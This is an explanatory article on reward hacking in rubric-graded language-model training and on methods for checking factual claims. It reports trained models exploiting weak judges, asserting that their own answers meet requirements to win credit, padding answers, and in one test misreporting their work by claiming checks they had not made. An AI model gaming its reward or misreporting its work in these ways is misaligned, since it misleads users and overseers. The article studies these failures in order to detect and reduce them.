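For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The training settings were otherwise the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers against the same rubrics. Training did not use the panel's verdicts, so the model could not learn the panel's particular weaknesses.

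### When the judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

A credit counted as wrong only if the panel was unanimous, which should make the rate an underestimate.

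| Subject | Training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two in three newly credited criteria were not met, according to the panel. The weak judge's score rose throughout the run, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. With the strong judge, the judge's score stayed close to the panel's.

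Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the model's medical answers, so this problem would have been hard to predict from its error rate. But training favours the answers that a judge overrates, so its mistakes become more common as the model learns. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

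The panel is also imperfect. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong training judge scored about 80. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been correct.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a rubric for the sticking drawer asked for three remedies and a reason for each, the judge might credit an answer that listed three remedies without reasons. In 34.6% of cases, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted content that was on topic but not what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

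Most of these mistakes reward vague or incomplete answers, so they are not direct evidence about fabrication. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models wrote that their own answers were correct or met the requirements, and the judge gave them credit for saying so. Scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such statements. After 600 steps, one model received full marks for all eight of its answers on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer rank those answers.

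*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that an independent quality score rose and then fell while the training score kept improving. According to the paper, a difference in strictness between judges can't explain this, because a stricter judge would lower the whole curve by a constant amount without making it turn downwards.

Developers who can't afford a panel may be able to detect the turning point from the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's own score did not indicate that training should stop.

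### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A stronger judge reduced the first problem but left the second. The three frontier models compared answers from the untrained model and from the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

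| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, rising by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85. These rubrics mostly reward completeness, since about nine-tenths of their weight is for things an answer should contain.

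The model isn't given the rubric, so it has no list of the facts a particular question requires. It can still raise its average score by adding content that rubrics often reward, such as safety disclaimers, which suit many questions. The share of disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any type. The share for criteria that required a specific fact rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

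Scores on criteria that forbid something fell instead, from 59.4% to 53.0%. This group includes bans on fabrication, such as making up eligibility criteria, and on other unwanted content. Scores on criteria that asked the judge to verify correctness rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, so a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that accuracy had improved.

The strong judge limited the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

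The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of the 718 questions that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

### Less accurate, or just longer?

After training, the model's medical answers were almost three times as long (5,778 characters, up from 2,086) and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers followed 200 questions through training and found that answers that met more of the rubric's presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false did not rise with the number of criteria met (correlation −0.01).

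The model may therefore have made errors at much the same rate as before, but in answers that contained more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two false ones, and an answer with 55 claims contains five or six. The rating for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can score lower even if its claims are just as reliable.

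Readers see more falsehoods either way, but the experiment doesn't show that training made the model more willing to assert things it had no basis for. The experiment also counts errors of every kind, not only fabricated facts. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They trained only one model in each configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

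### The frontier judges marked the trained model down

All three frontier models used as judges rated the trained model's answers as less accurate, by 0.55 to 1.11 points, even though they had no reference answers. An overall comparison by a strong AI judge may therefore detect a decline that the rubric misses.

However, these judges had unusually explicit instructions to count false claims and fabricated references, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. A judge that simply picks the more helpful answer might not do this. Conciseness also fell more than three times as far as factual correctness, so the judges may have preferred the untrained model mainly because its answers were shorter.

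The judges were also rating answers from a model that had not been trained to get high ratings from them. If a developer used those ratings as the reward, training would favour any made-up facts that the judges tend to miss, just as it favoured the weak judge's mistakes.

### Repeating the experiment

Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on RubricHub questions with a different judge, and the result in medicine was worse. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. Medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

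*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three runs each for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whereas the original experiment had no repeated runs. In medicine, the smaller model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer is appropriate for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

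The researchers attribute the fall in the appropriateness score to the way the reward adds up criteria. To test this, they kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, and an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9. Training the model to write answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

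An accurate answer can still be inappropriate, for example if it buries a correct referral under pages of true but unnecessary advice. The models also lost little medical knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger one's barely changed.

The results also depended on the subject and the judge. Appropriateness improved in writing tasks. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons without a rubric, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. Because judges can disagree this much, a developer can't rely on one judge model's overall comparison to reveal a decline.

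### Training on preferences

Evidence that training can increase false claims predates rubric rewards. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to write the preferred one and less likely to write the other. They first trained Llama-2 70B, an open model released in 2023, on human-written answers. The resulting model then rated its own answers on how well they followed instructions, and the researchers used those ratings to choose the pairs.

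After DPO, the model won 72.9% of comparisons with its earlier version on a general instruction-following test. This table shows how its factual accuracy changed on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Share of claims supported, before and after | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7%, 42.3% | 21.1, 24.6 | 26.8, 35.0 |
| Factual requests from a general test | 38.6%, 41.6% | 16.7, 22.9 | 29.0, 34.6 |
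| Mixed factual questions | 54.4%, 52.9% | 21.2, 28.1 | 25.8, 26.8 |

False claims increased on all three sets, but the share of supported claims rose on one of them. Biographies gained an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, while answers to the mixed questions gained 6.9 true claims and one false one. Rewarding detail seems to do the most harm where the model has little knowledge of the subject, as with obscure people.

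A smaller experiment in *FLAME* supports this explanation. The researchers had a model write biographies using retrieved documents, which made the biographies more accurate. They then used DPO to train a similar model, which had no access to the documents, to prefer these biographies to ones written without retrieval. After training, its share of supported claims fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and its false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. The model had apparently learned to include the kind of detail the documents had provided, and made it up without them. A rubric that rewards specific facts could have the same effect if the model hasn't learned those facts.

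Newer evidence on preference training is mixed. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary DPO to seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The hallucination rate, the share of answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, rose by 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points in five models and fell in two. The largest change was a decrease, from 42.4% to 30.2% in Qwen3-8B. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

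The effect depends on which answers the raters preferred. If the preferred answer contains an invented fact and the rejected one doesn't, DPO pushes the model towards the invention. If raters mostly prefer accurate answers, the same method can reduce errors.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely on questions with known answers. The model typically gets a point if its final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. A wrong guess therefore gets the same score as "I don't know", as in the exams that Kalai and colleagues describe.

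Li and Ng (2025) found in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that reasoning models hallucinated more than similar models that had not had this training. Their results table also includes two OpenAI models that they left out of that comparison. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
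| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its counterpart on every test, and OpenAI's did better. Developers change many other things between models, so neither pair isolates the effect of the reward. Some of the largest declines were in small models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7 on TruthfulQA, while the model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.9.

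Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. When correct answers are rare, most attempts get zero reward and give the model no signal to learn from, so it has to keep trying varied answers, many of them wrong. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also gets no signal to change, because its reward is zero every time. This explains how a confident error can survive training, but not whether training on final answers creates more such errors than it removes.

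### What frontier developers report

Anthropic's recent models show that more training doesn't have to increase fabrication. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reducing hallucinations was a core aim of that model's training. The model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic ran separate tests for made-up facts and for questions based on false assumptions.

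The problem persisted two months later. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. Neither account isolates the effect of the reward, so they can't confirm or rule out the mechanism found in small models.

Developers have responded to the growth in answer length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that frontier evaluations now penalise longer answers on HealthBench. If developers also use this penalty in training, it would discourage padding but do little to prevent invented studies, because each one adds only a sentence.

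## How is a single claim checked against evidence?

Kumar and colleagues found that judges were much more accurate when they had the right document. Most open-ended questions come without one, so a checker has to find its own evidence, usually one claim at a time.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model answers the question about the sticking drawer like this:

> Wood takes up moisture from humid air and swells, so the drawer sticks in summer. Rubbing a candle along the runners helps. The Ashdown Cabinet Workshop tested 50 drawers in 2017, and beeswax kept 41 of them from sticking for a year. It's a satisfying job!

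A language model first splits the answer into claims and drops any that evidence can't settle, such as the remark that the job is satisfying. It then rewrites each remaining claim so that it makes sense on its own, because a search for "beeswax kept 41 of them from sticking" doesn't specify what "them" refers to. The checker searches for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with the results and labels the claim.

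| Self-contained claim | Likely search results | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wood swells when it takes up moisture from humid air. | Many pages that agree | Supported |
| Swollen wood can make a drawer stick in summer. | Many pages that agree | Supported |
| Rubbing a candle along a drawer's runners helps it slide. | Woodworking advice that agrees | Supported |
| The Ashdown Cabinet Workshop tested 50 drawers in 2017. | Nothing about the workshop | Unsupported |
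| In that workshop's 2017 test, beeswax kept 41 of 50 drawers from sticking for a year. | Advice to use beeswax, but no such test | Unsupported |

A careless rewrite can hide a fabricated detail. If the model shortened the last claim to "beeswax stops drawers from sticking", ordinary woodworking advice would support it. The rewritten claim has to keep the source and the figures, because those are the fabricated parts.

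### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods from 2023 and 2024 that researchers still use. The earliest, FActScore, splits an answer into "atomic facts", statements with one piece of information each. Its developers designed it for biographies, which it checks against Wikipedia, and its way of extracting facts doesn't transfer to other subjects. It also treats every statement as checkable, so it might count the statement about the satisfying job as an unsupported fact.

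SAFE, from 2024, works on any subject and searches the web. It adds a step that replaces vague references such as "them" and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question. The VeriScore paper, published later that year, argues that the relevance step also removes many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims. Because it reads the surrounding sentences during extraction, it doesn't need a separate step to replace vague references. In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, VeriScore compared each claim with ten web search results.

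Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, propose a grader called FactForm, which searches Wikipedia using only the question, so a false claim in an answer can't lead it to pages that repeat the claim. It then summarizes the results in a short note with sources and uses that note to grade every answer to the question.

On short factual questions, FactForm withheld an average of 8% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 16% to 20% for AI judges that had only reference answers. Much of the improvement came from correct answers that were missing from the references. FactForm was slightly worse than the strictest of those judges at rejecting wrong answers, giving wrong answers 7% of full credit on average instead of 3%.

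FactForm would be less useful for the drawer answer. A note written from the question would explain swollen wood and perhaps recommend a wax, but it would be unlikely to mention the Ashdown workshop. Question-specific rubrics have the same problem. A checker has to search for the claim itself to catch a fabrication that nobody could predict.

### From labels to a score

If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is

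P = S ÷ T

The drawer answer has a precision of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Precision alone favours answers that make few claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that it is much easier for a model to state one correct fact than to state 50 without a mistake, yet both answers would have perfect precision.

A score therefore also needs a measure of coverage, but nobody can list every fact that a good open-ended answer might include. Researchers instead choose a number K of supported claims that they consider enough:

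coverage at K = min(1, S ÷ K)

F1@K combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number:

F1@K = 2 × P × coverage ÷ (P + coverage)

This table compares two invented answers with K set to 20.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Coverage | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Shorter | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The longer answer scores much higher despite its three unsupported claims. The shorter answer would score higher if K were 6 or below. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding another model to the comparison can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that such a change moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

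Guessing can also raise an answer's F1@K score. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being labelled supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is 20% for the shorter answer and 28% for the longer one, far below the 75% that Kalai and colleagues' three-point penalty would require.

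If an invented study adds one claim to the longer answer and the checker always flags it, the score falls only from 0.56 to 0.55. If the checker accepts invented studies more than 28% of the time, they raise the score on average. Coverage also counts supported claims that have nothing to do with the question, so a model can raise it with true filler.

Small scoring conventions can affect the result as much as the formula does. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, one model answered most general requests so briefly that there was nothing to check. Its precision was 0.101 if those replies counted as zero and 0.781 if they were left out.

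### Searching for errors that rubrics missed

Farrow and colleagues tested whether a search could find planted errors that rubrics had missed. They took 380 pairs of HealthBench answers in which the original and the altered answer had received the same score. They used a simplified version of SAFE, in which GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. The same model had applied the rubrics. They excluded omissions, such as a missing warning, because the checker would have no claim to look up.

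The checker listed the planted error among the answer's claims in 88.7% of the pairs. It found no support for 87.5% of these listed errors, so it caught about 78% of all planted errors. There were 29 to 36 pairs of each type, and the table shows seven of the eleven types.

| Planted error | Isolated as a claim | Flagged, if isolated | Caught overall | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.3% |
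| Wrong treatment | 100% | 97.2% | 97% | 61.1% |
| Wrong dose | 88.9% | 93.8% | 83% | 55.6% |
| Additional diagnosis | 88.9% | 90.6% | 81% | 61.1% |
| Under-triage | 93.1% | 74.1% | 69% | 62.1% |
| Wrong threshold | 83.3% | 73.3% | 61% | 52.8% |
| Over-triage | 63.9% | 87.0% | 56% | 52.8% |

The checker caught every piece of fabricated evidence, a type of error that HealthBench's rubrics almost never covered. It did worse with under-triage, one of the errors that rubrics catch best. Whether a patient can safely wait depends on that patient, so a web page may not settle it. The checker also often failed to isolate over-triage (sending someone to hospital unnecessarily), perhaps because an instruction to go to hospital doesn't look like a factual claim.

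However, the checker also flagged 55.3% of the originals, and nobody verified whether those flags were correct. The paper describes this figure in two ways. According to the main text, it is the share of original answers with at least one flagged claim. With about 32 claims per answer, wrongly flagging 2.5% of true claims would be enough to produce it. According to the note under the results, it is the share of claims that were flagged in their original form, before an error was planted in them. If so, the checker flagged more than half of these ordinary claims, which makes its 87.5% rate for planted errors much less impressive.

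On either reading, a rule that fails every flagged answer would fail more than half of the originals. Farrow and colleagues call the experiment prototyping work. It shows that a search can expose errors that a fixed rubric misses, but it doesn't show that this checker is accurate enough to grade answers without further review.

### False, unsupported or not found

A flagged claim isn't necessarily false. If the drawer answer said that wood shrinks in humid air, the search results would contradict it. A search would find nothing about the Ashdown test, or about a real test that a workshop had described only in a printed newsletter. Most checkers give all three claims the same label.

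Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore's labels were right. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing the labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted. It was correct on only 65% of those it had rejected, even though the researchers counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. Both also judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

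If these rates applied to the longer answer in the F1@20 example, the evidence would really support about 9.8 of its 12 claims instead of 9, for a precision of about 0.81. This correction is uncertain because the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, and the disputed ones were probably harder.

A checker could use different labels for claims the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. FactForm does something similar for short answers. When an answer doesn't match the reference, it gets full marks if the note supports it and zero if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the judge falls back on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 to an answer it rates as correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and zero if it rates the answer as wrong. For an obscure study, however, this fallback relies on the judge's memory, which the search was meant to replace.

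How much a failed search means also depends on the claim. A court decision with a reference number, such as *R v J*, should appear in a legal database, so failing to find it there is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. A workshop's test of 50 drawers might never have been published online, so failing to find it is weaker evidence. A checker that treats both failures alike will either accept invented court cases or reject true but obscure details.

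### Sources and dates

The source used to check claims can affect a score more than the model being tested. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported about two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about twenty points for every model that answered at length and changed the ranking of those models.

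A wider search finds more support for a claim, but some of it may be wrong. In May 2025, a checker searching for the novel *Tidewater Dreams* could have found it in the Chicago Sun-Times summer reading list and wrongly concluded that it existed. A careful checker would also look for the publisher's page.

A judge model without search has difficulty checking claims about recent events. Farrow and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether answers contained fabricated evidence, and it flagged 90.6% of those with a planted fake study. When they replaced the fake studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated. One of its explanations was that the study must be fictional because 2026 "is in the future". It also flagged 8 out of 10 real studies from before 2024, so outdated knowledge was only part of the problem. The judge apparently tended to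 flag almost any study it didn't recognise.

A search can supply the missing record, but that helps only if the judge uses it. Krumdick and colleagues' judges sometimes contradicted the reference answers they were instructed to follow, and a judge might disregard a search result in the same way. Farrow and colleagues don't report testing the real studies with search.

### Time and money

A checker that handles 32 claims separately needs at least 32 searches and 32 comparisons for one answer. Chen and colleagues at Meta report that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, mostly because it runs its steps in sequence. They wrote a version that extracts claims from all the sentences at once and runs the searches and comparisons in parallel, which reduces the time to less than five seconds.

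That difference matters most in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, one pass through the questions produces about 200,000 answers. Checking them one after another would take about 278 days at two minutes each, or about 12 days at five seconds each. Developers can check many answers at once, but they still pay for every search and every call to a model.

Splitting answers into more claims makes checking more expensive. Farrow and colleagues also tried MedScore, a checker built for medical answers, which can use a collection of medical texts instead of the open web. MedScore produced an average of 170 claims per answer, about five times as many as their simplified SAFE, and checking them all with GPT-4.1 would have exceeded their remaining budget. The medical collection alone needed about 300 gigabytes of memory.

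The result also depends on how the checker splits an answer into claims. The Ashdown test accounted for two of the five claims in the drawer answer, but a different split might have made it one of four. When Amatya and colleagues ran the VeriScore software twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Small differences in precision between two models may therefore reflect only how their answers were split.

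### How developers measure factual errors

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna that the company added to ChatGPT in August. An AI grader with web access looked for factual errors in answers to three sets of prompts:

- conversations typical of ChatGPT use that depend heavily on facts
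- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI measured the share of claims that contained an error and the share of answers that contained at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts likely to cause errors, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter errors. Its description of the tests doesn't include the grader's error rate.

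The two measures can give very different results for the same model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's on conversations that users had flagged, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. If a model's error rate per claim fell by 23% while its answers grew from 20 claims to 26, about the same share of answers would contain an error.

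Absolute error rates are hard to compare between tests. In an older chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In a later OpenAI test reported by the news site Aigazine, the same model got 1.1% of its claims wrong, but 7.3% of its answers had a major error. The newer GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong in that test, and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims fell between the two tests while its rate of answers with major errors rose, so the prompts, settings or grading probably changed.

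OpenAI also estimates how often its models deceive users in typical conversations, including by fabricating facts. Its estimate for fabricated facts was higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that some of the flagged cases are false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations. If a name or document the user supplied has been removed, the grader might well flag the model's reference to it as fabricated.

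OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a narrower check, which tests whether the new model repeats a specific error that a user has reported. This gives the grader a particular falsehood to look for, much as a question-specific criterion would, but it can't detect new fabrications, so OpenAI also counts answers that contain any error. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings where the models spend little time reasoning.

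A web search can't check what a model claims to have done or been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations* says Anthropic tests for "input hallucinations" separately from factual ones. To test for invented actions, OpenAI sets up situations where it already knows the truth. In one test, it gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a similar test on coding tasks, Sol misreported its work four times as often, for example by claiming checks it had not made.

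## How should a factuality check enter the rubric?

A developer who can check facts still has to decide how the result should change the score. The smallest change is to add one criterion to the rubric, and the largest is to replace the rubric score with an overall verdict. This table gives sample wording for five options, adapted from prompts and criteria by Ryu and colleagues and Farrow and colleagues.

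| Option | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| One general line | "Every claim in the answer is correct, and none is invented." |
| Heavier weights | "The answer makes no false statements", weighted above anything an invention could gain on other criteria |
| Named error types | "The answer cites a study, statistic or guideline that does not exist", with a penalty of 7 points |
| A judgement on each sentence | "Is this sentence correct? If you can't confirm it, answer no. Does the answer need it?" |
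| An overall comparison | "Rate both answers for coverage, factual correctness and necessity, then choose the better one." |

Ryu and colleagues tested all of these except named error types. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions, with a separate run for each reward. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the finished models on other questions from the same collection.

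| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general lines added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier weights on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two questions about every sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
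| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |
| Overall comparison | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

Coverage is the share of the rubric's weight that an answer earns. Precision is the share of its sentences that GPT-5.4 rated both correct and necessary. This is stricter than factual precision, because a true but unnecessary sentence lowers the score. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. FORK is the researchers' own method, which also judges every sentence.

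### One general line

Ryu and colleagues added two lines to every rubric. One required every claim to be correct, "with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident", and the other required every part of the answer to be needed. On a seven-point rating of factual correctness, the model trained with these lines scored 3.76 and the model trained without them scored 3.77. The lines helped somewhat more on HealthBench, where the win rate rose from 7.1% to 18.5%.

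A yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer gives the training algorithm little information about which answers are better. If all 16 answers to a question contain an error, a strict judge fails all 16, and the factuality line gives them the same score. The factuality lines probably also carried little weight, since the RubricHub rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined had about 26 criteria per question.

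### Heavier weights and vetoes

Weighting all rubric criteria equally can produce absurd rankings. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong, but has a heading and a friendly closing, scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

Their remedy is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for the question, and to repeat this for every pair in both orders. If the model's choice changes with the order, neither criterion gains from that comparison. The method then calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons. A rubric with 26 criteria needs at least 650 requests, but only once per question, because every answer to that question uses the same weights. On six sets of paired answers, scores using these weights matched the preferred answers better than scores using equal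 weights.

However, this method sets weights by importance alone. As the drawer example showed, the weight that accuracy needs also depends on how often the judge catches an invention. Almost any judge knows the capital of France, so a heavier weight is enough to penalize an answer that gets it wrong. It would do much less against an invention like the Ashdown workshop's test of beeswax, which a judge is less likely to catch.

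Ryu and colleagues had the judge raise the weights of absence-based criteria as it scored each answer. They told it that an answer violating such a criterion should lose at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more presence-based ones, even if that took several times the highest existing weight. Precision was still slightly lower than with the standard rubric. One likely reason is that a heavier weight doesn't help when the judge misses an error, because the false answer gets the same extra points as the honest one. Another is that many absence-based criteria have nothing to do with truth.

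*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, uses a veto instead of a weight. Some criteria describe a pitfall to avoid, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit from all the positive criteria. Under this rule, the drawer answer with the invented test would score 0 if the judge noticed the invention and 10 if it didn't, while the honest answer would score 5. Inventing the test would therefore score higher on average unless the judge caught at least half of such inventions. If the judge caught 30%, the average would be 7. A false alarm would reduce the honest answer's score to 0, a problem that vetoes share with all-or-nothing factuality rewards.

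### Criteria that name an error

A criterion can also describe a type of error for the judge to look for without stating the fact. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their thirteen error types into a criterion worth −7 points, the average penalty in their HealthBench sample. GPT-4.1 applied these criteria to 500 original answers and to 1,921 copies with one planted error each. This table compares the results for eight of the types with those from HealthBench's own rubrics.

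| Planted error | Caught by the criterion naming it | Original scored higher under HealthBench's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 18.8% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 46.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 60.5% |
| Additional diagnosis | 59.5% | 19.0% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 19.9% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 15.8% |

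The two columns measure slightly different things, and the HealthBench figures include some random variation between gradings. Still, it is clear that naming the error helped the judge catch fabricated evidence and additional diagnoses, which HealthBench's rubrics seldom covered. It helped little with doses and thresholds, because a judge looking for a wrong dose still has to know the right one. It did worse than the existing rubrics on under-triage, which physicians had often anticipated.

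The 90.6% for fabricated evidence doesn't show that the judge can tell real studies from invented ones, since it also flagged nearly all the real studies that Farrow and colleagues substituted for the fake ones. It flagged only 1.1% of the corresponding original answers, but those may have cited few specific studies. In training, the criterion could teach a model to stop citing any studies, even real ones, so it needs a search to support it.

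The criteria also overlapped. Among answers with a planted treatment error, 72.5% met at least one criterion for a different type of error, so adding up the penalties may penalize the same mistake twice. The criterion for failing to ask the patient for information was unusable because the judge applied it to about 45% of the original answers.

### A judgement on every sentence

FORK keeps the ordinary rubric and adds a score for precision. It works as follows:

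1. A language model splits the answer into sentences. It replaces words such as "it" where a sentence wouldn't make sense alone, and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, which gives the usual coverage score.
3. For each of those criteria, the judge lists the sentences that helped to meet it. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its sentences share equally. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter.
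4. The judge chooses a threshold for the answer. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
5. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is correct. One false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.

Precision is the number of sentences that are both necessary and correct, divided by the number of sentences. The reward combines it with coverage:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

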